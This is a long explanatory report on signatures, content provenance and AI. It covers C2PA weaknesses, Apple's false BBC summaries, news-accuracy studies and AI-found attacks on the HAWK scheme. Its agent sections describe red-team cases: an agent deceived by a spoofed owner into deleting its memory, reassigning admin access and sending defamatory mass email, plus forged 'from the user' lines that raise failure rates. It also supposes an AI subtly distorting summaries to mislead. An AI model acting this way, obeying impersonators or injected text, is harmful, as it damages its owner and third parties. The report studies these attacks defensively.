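Nikon has not restored the service. It was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Stout wrote in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* on 2 December that Nikon's service had yet to return.

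An AI system with only a network connection could not have repeated Horshack's demonstration, because somebody had to handle the camera. The AI system would not need this physical help to use an editing program on a computer it controls.

### Why checking tools still accepted the picture

Revoking a certificate works only if the verification program checks for revocation. C2PA's shared software could run this check, but in September 2025 the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his false pictures failed verification. He then asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic.

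The tools were following the standard. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, explain that the standard deliberately makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only permitted method is an online query to the certificate authority, which could reveal to the authority whose pictures people are examining. The standard forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which Golaszewski and colleagues argue would be more private because the checking program would fetch the whole list and search it locally.

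They date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they ran a picture signed by Horshack's camera through two approved checking tools. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

C2PA recommends that the signing device record the certificate's status when it signs, or that someone add the status later. If someone steals the key afterward, the record still shows that the certificate was good when the photographer used it. The record would not have exposed the pug photograph, because Nikon had not yet revoked the certificate when the camera signed the image.

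Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher from the US National Security Agency, found other weaknesses:

- Someone can replace a trusted time stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves the location out of the hard binding. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and an approved tool displayed the false place without a warning.
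- A picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed.
- C2PA approves products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without examining the source code.

The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Before this study, C2PA had published a general reply to critics, saying that the certificates rest on more than 30 years of practice and that its approval programme holds manufacturers to security requirements. That reply addresses doubts about the underlying technology better than it addresses these findings, which concern how C2PA combined the parts. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining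 ones.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Many AI image generators also mark their pictures with an invisible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a matching program can read. Because the watermark is in the pixels, it usually survives compression and the removal of the manifest. A picture's manifest and watermark can therefore contradict each other.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested this with 500 AI-generated images. They gave some copies a watermark and a manifest that declared the AI origin. Other copies had the same watermark, but their manifest recorded only an edit in a photo program and omitted the AI origin, as the standard allows. They then submitted both versions of an image to the public checking website of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe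 and others founded in 2019 to promote this kind of provenance. The site displayed the first version as AI-generated and the second as edited by a human. In both cases its only warning was that it did not recognise the researchers' home-made certificate.

The remedy they propose is to read both signals and compare them:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Result of the joint check |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not found | No evidence either way |
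| No | Found | Evidence of AI origin, but no signed history |
| Yes | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, declares AI origin | Found | Openly AI-made |
| Yes, does not declare AI origin | Found | Contradiction |

The watermark consisted of 256 bits, and the check counted it as found if at least 75% of them matched. On unmarked images an average of 50.2% matched, about what chance would give. If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, the probability that an unmarked image reaches 75% is less than one in a trillion. On marked images an average of 99.9% matched, and no image fell below 90%, even after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

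The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly. These were seven versions of each of 500 originals: one with neither signal, one with only a watermark, one with an accurate manifest and four with a misleading manifest, three of which the researchers had also compressed, cropped or degraded. The result is good evidence that comparing the two signals is easy, but weaker evidence about real use. Every test image was AI-made, so the set included no genuine photographs with valid manifests, for which a false alarm would do the most harm. The researchers also used a single, very robust watermark and controlled both the marking and the reading.

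A determined attacker can often remove a watermark, leaving the misleading manifest with nothing to contradict it. Others have also shown how to transplant watermarks from one image to another, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate a picture but doesn't settle which signal is wrong. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that editing programs check for a watermark before they sign. This would catch a careless user or an AI system that works through ordinary software, but not anyone who had removed the watermark first.

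### Making genuine pictures look artificial

An attacker can also use truthful credentials to discredit a real photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a "reversal" attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine picture. The tool correctly signs a manifest recording that AI modified part of the image. If a social media site reduces this record to the label "AI", viewers may dismiss a real event as fabricated.

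Checking the signature or the digests wouldn't catch this, because every statement in the manifest is true. The joint check wouldn't either, because it has no category for a real photograph with a small AI edit. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed, next to a thumbnail of the original, so viewers can decide whether the edit matters. That would work for a retouched corner of the sky, as long as viewers open the details.

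They also worked through every combination of results that a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint could produce. A fingerprint here is an approximate digest that stays similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Only 20 of the 60 combinations justified high confidence. In each of these, either the file had a valid manifest with a matching digest, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose digest matched the file. They recommend that public checking tools show only these results and leave the weaker signals to forensic specialists.

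Microsoft's analysis assumed that the signing took place on well-protected servers. Young and colleagues think that an ordinary offline camera cannot support high confidence, because its owner can tamper with it at leisure. They recommend a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that isolates the key and the signing process from the rest of the device. Since version 2.3, certificates can state how secure the signing device is. An enclave that guarded only the key would not have stopped Horshack, who never needed to extract it. The hardware would also have to ensure that the image came from the sensor.

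Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records depth information when a photo is taken, which can show that the camera faced a real three-dimensional scene and not a screen. Stout notes that the system can't distinguish the two in some conditions.

### Which devices sign and which platforms tell their users

By December 2026, several camera makers offered signing, though often only to some customers. According to Stout, Leica built it into several models, and Canon introduced a system for news organisations in May. Sony had offered signing to news organisations since 2023 and opened its service to individual photographers on 2 December. Fujifilm and Panasonic supported the standard but had not released a product.

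Phones could spread signing much faster. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* credits Google's Pixel 10 with bringing it to millions of people. Samsung's approach with the Galaxy S25 was less useful. According to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, the phone added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, so untouched photographs had no proof of origin.

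OpenAI's and Google's AI generators attach C2PA manifests. Meta's uses an older, unsigned label in the file. Many smaller generators do neither. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarks and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

Platforms have promised to read these signals and tell their users about them. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, reporters uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed its origin, in the clip's description. In a larger test, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (about 33%).

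Indicator repeated the exercise in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About one third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

This is partly because platforms look for different signals. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some of Meta's AI images while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. Pinterest read the manifests from OpenAI's generator but not those from Google's.

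These tests measured whether platforms labelled AI-made posts. They do not show how often a genuine photograph keeps its camera's credentials after upload, which matters more to a photographer who wants to prove a picture is real.

### What a missing credential proves

As with email, a person or AI system can publish a fabricated picture without a signature, and viewers will see nothing unusual. For two weeks in mid-2025, PetaPixel tried a browser extension that displays Content Credentials and found it mostly useless because almost no photographs online had them.

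The effect of a missing credential on the odds that a picture is fabricated can be written as a ratio:

R = P(no credential | fabricated) / P(no credential | genuine)

Suppose that no fabricated picture has a credential. If 1% of genuine pictures have one, R = 1 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01, and a missing credential hardly changes the odds that a picture is fabricated. If 90% of genuine pictures have one, R = 1 / 0.10 = 10, and suspicion becomes reasonable. On a platform that removes every credential, R = 1, and a missing credential doesn't change the odds.

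PetaPixel argues that the industry should focus on signing genuine photographs rather than labeling AI images, because once nearly every real picture has a credential, viewers can distrust the rest. But camera makers told PetaPixel that they were waiting for publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

Young and colleagues warn that if credentials succeed, viewers may come to doubt genuine pictures without them, such as those taken by ordinary people who record human rights abuses with whatever device they have. Viewers would then find a witness whose old phone can't attach credentials less believable than a propagandist whose camera can.

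### Objections and the supporters' replies

Pictures most often lose their credentials when people upload them to social media. The sites resize and compress pictures, which changes the file's digest, and often discard the manifest as well. To address this, C2PA offers "durable" credentials, which keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A watermark or fingerprint in the stripped picture then leads back to that copy. But the digest in the recovered manifest won't match a resized picture, so Young and colleagues would not count the result as high confidence. C2PA recommends that a person review matches found by fingerprint. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Young accepts that certain platforms can't be stopped from removing the signals.

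Cost is less of an obstacle for professionals than for everyone else. Sony charges $24.99 a year for the licence to sign still pictures. With the licence, its free plan includes one credit a month to issue shareable reports, and 30 credits cost $7.99 a month. Supporters point out that the standard is open and that the Content Authenticity Initiative gives away software for it. Phones that sign pictures at no extra charge probably suit amateurs better.

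Photographers who work with confidential sources have more reason to hesitate, because a signature, a time and a place can help identify who was present. Sony lets its customers choose most of what a report reveals, and Microsoft has released prototype software that adds stronger privacy protection to C2PA signing. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the hard binding, so the owner can delete it without breaking the signature, but a stranger can also replace it. Golaszewski and colleagues propose extra signatures that would let the location be deleted but not replaced.

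The last dispute is about who controls the trust list. A photographer's signature can be mathematically valid and still trigger a warning if C2PA has not accepted the certificate's issuer, as happened with Nemecek's test certificate. C2PA replies that any certificate authority that meets its published requirements can apply, and that web browsers have long depended on similar lists. This is a fair defence of having a list, but it would be more convincing if the approval programme tested products independently, since a list is useful only if its members are trustworthy. Meanwhile, news agencies have worked with individual manufacturers: the Associated Press with Sony, Reuters with Canon and Agence France-Presse with Nikon. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* warns that these partnerships could split the market into incompatible systems.

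### Legal duties in December 2026

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and professional users of AI to disclose that their deepfakes are artificial, with some exceptions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks, but not generators released after 2 August 2026. The Act does not prescribe Content Credentials or any other particular technology.

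California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, also set 2 August 2026 as its starting date. It covers providers of generative AI with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users the option of adding a visible one, and provide a free detection tool.

From 1 January 2027, the California law requires large online platforms to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what they find and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. Makers of cameras and phones have until 2028 to offer signing on new devices. In December 2026, therefore, the duties in both laws fall mainly on those who make or publish AI content, and neither law requires a camera to sign a genuine photograph.

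## Apple's AI summaries that changed BBC news alerts

In December 2024, some iPhone users saw a notification under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of a health insurance executive in New York, but he had not shot himself, nor had the BBC reported that he had. Apple's software had condensed several genuine BBC alerts into one line and got the first item wrong. The error was accidental, unlike Horshack's demonstration with the Nikon camera. The alerts reached the phone intact, and the software changed their meaning before anyone read them.

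### The complaint and the relaunch

The feature was part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools that Apple had launched in Britain that week. According to the BBC, the other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, which probably made the false one more believable. Three weeks earlier, the software had reportedly summarised a New York Times article about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". According to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025), another summary with the BBC logo said that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet begun.

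The BBC complained in December 2024. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update that would make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this did not go far enough. After a further mistake with a Washington Post alert, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in mid-January. It kept them for other apps but displayed them in italics. Reporters Without Borders said Apple should not bring the news summaries back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard no language model could meet.

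Apple brought news summaries back in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system, and said it had improved them. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* lists them among the features of iOS 26. Users now choose which categories of app to summarise, and each news summary appears in italics with a note that Apple Intelligence wrote it, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). News is the only category with a red warning on the setup screen. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

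### Why a signature on the alert would not have helped

Suppose that the BBC had signed each alert and the phone had checked all three signatures. Every check would have passed. The phone's language model would then have computed

m′ = f(m(1), m(2), m(3))

where m(1) to m(3) are the alerts, f is the model and m′ is the summary. The BBC never signed m′, and testing it against the BBC's signatures would not have exposed the error, because an accurate summary would have failed the same test. The reader saw only m′, next to the BBC's logo.

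The BBC would also have struggled to notice false summaries. As Willison (2024) understood it, a small Apple model wrote the summaries on the phone itself. If so, the false text never passed through the BBC's servers. The evidence was screenshots, and the BBC could not verify the one of the "Netanyahu arrested" summary.

Apple's software made conspicuous mistakes about famous people. An AI system in the same position that was trying to mislead someone could make a smaller change, such as turning a minister's "may" into "will", or leave one alert out of the summary. It could also target a single reader.

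### Showing the original, labelling the summary or signing it

The surest way to catch a false summary is to read the original. A phone could use ordinary code, rather than the language model, to display the signed alert beside the summary. But people use summaries to avoid reading the original. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

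Software could do part of the checking. If a summary contains a quotation, a program can search the signed original for exactly those words. A phone could also shorten an alert by cutting words without rewording the rest, so that every word on the screen came from the BBC. Cuts could still change the meaning, for example by removing "allegedly".

A label shows readers that a machine wrote the text, but not whether the text is right. The false alert about Mangione already had an icon marking it as a summary. Apple's red warning appears when someone turns the feature on, perhaps months before they see a false summary. In a nine-country survey reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), an average of 24% of respondents said they had seen an AI label in the past week. That figure depends on what people noticed and remembered, so it doesn't show how much AI text had no label.

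EU transparency law may not cover summaries like Apple's, because a summary that a phone writes for its owner is arguably not published. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) explains that an EU transparency rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public began to apply on 2 August 2026. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

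Apple could also have the phone sign the summary as the software's own work:

s = Sign(sk, m′, H(m(1)), H(m(2)), H(m(3)), model version, time)

Here sk is a key that belongs to the summarising software. The signature would show that Apple's software wrote the words and which alerts it had used, so the BBC could have confirmed that a screenshot was genuine. Content Credentials could hold a record of this kind. But the signature would also verify on a false summary. The key would be stored on a phone that its owner controls, and the owner might get the software to sign a summary of invented alerts, much as Horshack did with his camera. If the software summarised private messages, the record could help someone prove which messages a person had received.

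### How often AI assistants misrepresent the news

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a much larger test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant added. The EBU's toolkit for the study defined a "significant" issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

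| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's sourcing problems raised the overall rate considerably, as the other three assistants averaged about 34%. Accuracy varied much less between assistants, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

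These error rates do not apply to summaries like Apple's, because the assistants had to find sources and answer a question, whereas Apple's software already had the text. The result for quotations is closer to the Apple case, because it concerns words that an assistant attributed to someone. Significant problems with quotations appeared in 12% of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Searching the original for the quoted words would have revealed that change, but not ChatGPT's attribution of a Ukrainian minister's genuine words to President Zelensky.

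The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting was involved, so they knew the material well but may have judged strictly. The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, and the share of answers with significant issues in its results fell from 51% to 37% in the second round. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

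Errors also damage trust in the publisher. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. They might still trust it less even if a signature correctly traced the errors to the AI assistant.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and does not seem to have repeated the study. The companies have since replaced the models it tested. More recently, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The questions and scoring differed from the EBU's, so the two studies can't show a trend.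 The audience has grown, and one in five Britons now use AI to access news, according to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

### An agent that took a stranger for its owner

A false news summary misleads the person who reads it, but an assistant that acts on messages can also mislead other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

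One researcher changed their Discord display name to match Chris's, the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation in that channel and accepted the researcher as Chris. At the researcher's request, it deleted the files that held its memory and instructions and reassigned administrative access.

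After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash about an invented emergency, made defamatory claims about a supposed attacker, and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its full mailing list, and recipients were asking about the message within minutes. The false story came in a genuine email from Ash's own account, so email authentication could not have exposed it.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues present their cases as exploratory.

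One suggestion is to store the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not necessarily elsewhere. A public key would work on any service. The owner's device would sign each command together with the time and a serial number, and the agent's software would run Verify before passing the command to the language model. Display names would then have no effect on who could give orders. The software has to do the checking because a persuasive stranger might get the model to skip it.

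### What one forged line did to five models

Many agents rely on a written label to judge where a message came from. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested such labels in three agent programs, each with five language models from Chinese companies. Another agent sent a malicious request, and the program added a strong label marking it as untrusted and from another agent. In half of the trials with that label, the attacker added one line claiming the message came directly from the user.

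Han counted a failure whenever the model did not fully refuse, even if another safeguard then stopped the attack. Each figure below covers 100 trials, 20 with each model.

| Agent program | Failures with a strong label | Failures with the same label and a forged line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | 34% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 28% | 23% |

The rise from 13% to 52% therefore combines the results of five models run in one program. Claude Code is Anthropic's program, but Han did not run it with Anthropic's models. The small fall for OpenClaw could easily be chance. The models also differed greatly. Across the three programs, the forged line raised the failure rate of Kimi K2.7 Code from 62% to 95%, and that of GLM-5.3 from zero to 10%.

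Labels still helped, as Claude Code failed in 74% of trials without any label, even when the attacker forged nothing. But labels had less influence than the agent's memory. In four set-ups with a DeepSeek model, the failure rate was 40% without a relevant memory, 81% when the agent had a record of a similar task succeeding, and 6% when it had a record of one failing.

All these labels were plain text, and Han warns against applying the results to signed labels. A signature would let the program verify who sent the message. But the model would still receive the forged line and might treat it as genuine, so the program needs to act on the signature itself, regardless of the model's output.

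### Signed labels inside agent software

Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, built a system that works this way. All of an agent's tools, such as those for reading images or sending email, run through a trusted layer of software. When a tool returns text from a risky source, the layer attaches a label:

label = HMAC(k, text, tool, trust level, origin, inputs)

HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function, like the tags that protect Signal messages. The key k never leaves the layer, so the agent can't make or alter a label. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text also counts as untrusted. Before a critical action, such as sending an email or exporting data, the layer checks its own record of what the agent has read and blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced it. The layer uses its own record because a compromised agent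 could present a valid label from some harmless text.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 malicious messages with instructions hidden in images. All succeeded without a defence, 62.5% got past a keyword filter, and none got past cryptographically signed labels. An unsigned tracking system did just as well within one program, but failed when a label had to pass through a compromised agent. Signing is therefore most useful where several agents hand work to each other.

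Strict blocking also limited the agents to completing 67% of legitimate tasks, until the researchers added an audited way to approve trusted material, which raised the figure to 100%. The system's designers ran this small test themselves and covered only one kind of attack. The protection depends on every tool going through the layer. It applies only to critical actions, and displaying a summary is not one, so a malicious email could still distort what the assistant tells its user about their mail.

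### Authentic messages that the user never wrote

Suppose the minister lets an assistant send email from the ministry account and sign it with the minister's personal key. Something the assistant reads then leads it to tell the colleague that the minister opposes the amendment. The email passes every check because the minister authorized the assistant to use both the account and the key.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. In one example, an agent saves a helpful-looking tip from a stranger's email, including a web address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up what the tip described, and the agent creates a scheduled task that contacts that web address. The software treats the command as the owner's. The owner did give it, but didn't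 know where the address came from.

They propose a gate that computes a digest of each consequential action:

d = H(type of action, sources, details, destination, device)

The owner approves that digest through a separate channel that the language model cannot write to. The approval works only once. If the agent changes the recipient or a word of the message, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies. Maloyan and Namiot prove that the gate is sound under seven assumptions about the surrounding software, but they have not measured how well it stops attacks. Their published code covers only five of the ten points where the software must check.

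Someone who has to approve fifty messages a day will soon stop reading them. The minister could reserve approval for important mail and let the assistant send the rest from its own address with its own key, which would work like the identifiers researchers have proposed for AI agents. The colleague could then tell the two kinds of message apart if the mail program made the difference obvious. The approval screen would also have to show the full text and the recipient, because a minister who saw only the assistant's summary could approve a message without knowing what it said.

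## The AI-found attack on the HAWK signature scheme

In the eight cases so far, nobody broke the mathematics of a signature. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real messages, but by December AI models had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day.

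### The claim that cryptography holds against any intelligence

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, argue that cryptography can restrain an AI system however intelligent it becomes. They assume an adversary with "infinite intelligence" that knows all of the system's source code. They place a simple program between this adversary and the machinery it operates to check each command against a set of signed rules. They write that cryptographic guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level", provided that the mathematical assumptions stay valid and nobody leaks the secret keys.

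The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that nobody knows how hard the problems behind public-key schemes are. An adversary with unlimited intelligence would know the fastest method that exists for solving them, including any that humans have missed.

Wang and colleagues also say that such an adversary could only try every possible key. For a 256-bit key, they calculate that this would take 8 billion powerful processors about 6 × 10^47 years. That claim is wrong for the public-key schemes they mention, because mathematicians have long known how to find a 256-bit elliptic curve key in about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. At one step per clock cycle, better mathematics alone cuts the time for the same processors to roughly three billion years, though that is still far out of reach.

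### How Claude weakened HAWK

HAWK is built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains that the designers started with a highly structured lattice and hid it by transforming it. Anyone who worked out how the hidden lattice matches the original could recover the secret key and sign as its owner.

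HAWK's short signatures made it attractive. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, gives their length as 555 bytes, whereas the shortest take 2,420 bytes in ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST has standardised. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and NIST moved it to a third round in May 2026. NIST also asked for more study of the fairly new mathematical problem behind it.

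Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of Mythos Preview worked on the problem together. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy considered the crucial idea but dismissed it too early, and another later found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

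The idea was a symmetry, a way of moving HAWK's lattice so that it lands exactly on itself. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could find a suitable symmetry efficiently could attack HAWK, but they did not know whether one was within reach. With the symmetry that Mythos found, the estimated cost of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The improvement is

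2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 = 67,108,864

or about 67 million times. At a billion steps a second, 2^64 steps would take 585 years and 2^38 less than five minutes. The real attack takes a few hours, because each step involves more than one operation. Anthropic's research paper counts the cost in two other ways, which give improvements of about 17 million and 4 million times.

HAWK's designers had published the smallest version as a challenge for attackers and did not propose it for real use. Larger keys remained impractical to attack because the cost still grows exponentially. The attack roughly halves the number of dimensions an attacker has to search, which halves the exponent:

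2^(a·n) becomes about 2^(a·n/2)

Here n measures the size of the key and a is a constant. If n = 256 gives 2^38, then n = 512 gives about 2^76, or 275 billion times as much work. That is too much for almost anyone, but well short of the safety margin designers want in a scheme meant to last for decades. HAWK's designers could have restored the margin by doubling the key size, but that would have sacrificed the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. They withdrew it from NIST's competition on 29 July, a day after the announcement.

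The symmetry is specific to HAWK's lattice, so the attack did not carry over to other schemes. ML-DSA and Falcon, a close relative of HAWK that NIST is standardising, also use lattices but depend on different hard problems from HAWK.

### One missing step

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that the scheme was not completely broken. He said three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and admitted that "we went one step too far" in the pursuit of efficiency. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an attack himself, thought only one modest step had been missing. Another person reached similar results later that week without using the model.

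Saarinen also found that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients. The attack used existing tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, so it is limited evidence of the model's originality. It is still bad news for other schemes, because the field has few experts and many published ideas that nobody has fully pursued, and an AI system can pursue them all for the price of the computing.

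Cong Ling wrote to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". In June, Ling and colleagues had proposed a much faster attack on HAWK that rested on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen spent two days testing it with the help of Anthropic and OpenAI models and found that one assumption failed, which ruled out the attack a few weeks before Anthropic announced a valid one.

Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, in a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. Mythos found the method in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. An attack that recovers a key is easier to check, since anyone can run it and see whether the forged signature verifies. A forger could therefore have an AI system generate many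 possible attacks and test them to find one that works.

### Why refuting a famous hypothesis did not produce forgeries

The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that leading cryptographers were concerned in October after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, quotes a Johns Hopkins University expert as saying, "We might lose public key cryptography." On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

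The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one has to hold. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least

2^(c·n)

steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant c greater than zero. The new algorithms do better, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

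A forger can write "find s such that Verify(pk, m, s) is true" as a 3-SAT puzzle, and any solution would contain a valid signature. But Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. Nobody could write down a puzzle that large, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, and a puzzle for a real signature would be far smaller.

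A better algorithm of this kind would not necessarily be fatal either. The best known methods for factoring already take less than exponential time, and RSA, the oldest widely used signature scheme, has remained usable with longer keys. A method that solved every 3-SAT puzzle in polynomial time would undermine all signature schemes in principle, but it would also prove that P equals NP. The refutation does not prove that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

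The hypothesis also concerned only the hardest puzzles, but a signature scheme needs nearly every randomly generated key to be hard to recover. Claude had found its attack on HAWK by June, months before the refutation.

### The warnings of December 2026

Anthropic's next result, a quantum algorithm that attacks module lattices, bears more directly on the new standards because ML-DSA depends on these structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the standards' resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than expected if designers scaled them up. At the standards' present size, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*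 (2026) that it would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the algorithm does not break lattice cryptography.

Anthropic found no better attack on these lattices that runs on ordinary computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects somebody to improve the quantum attack soon, but does not know whether the improvement will make the standards easier to break.

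On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but said that the findings did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

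Outsiders have tried to work out which schemes the discoveries affect. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the large curves P-384 and P-521, but still allowed RSA. He concludes that the common 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bellovin reads the advice similarly and infers that AI has made no progress on factoring.

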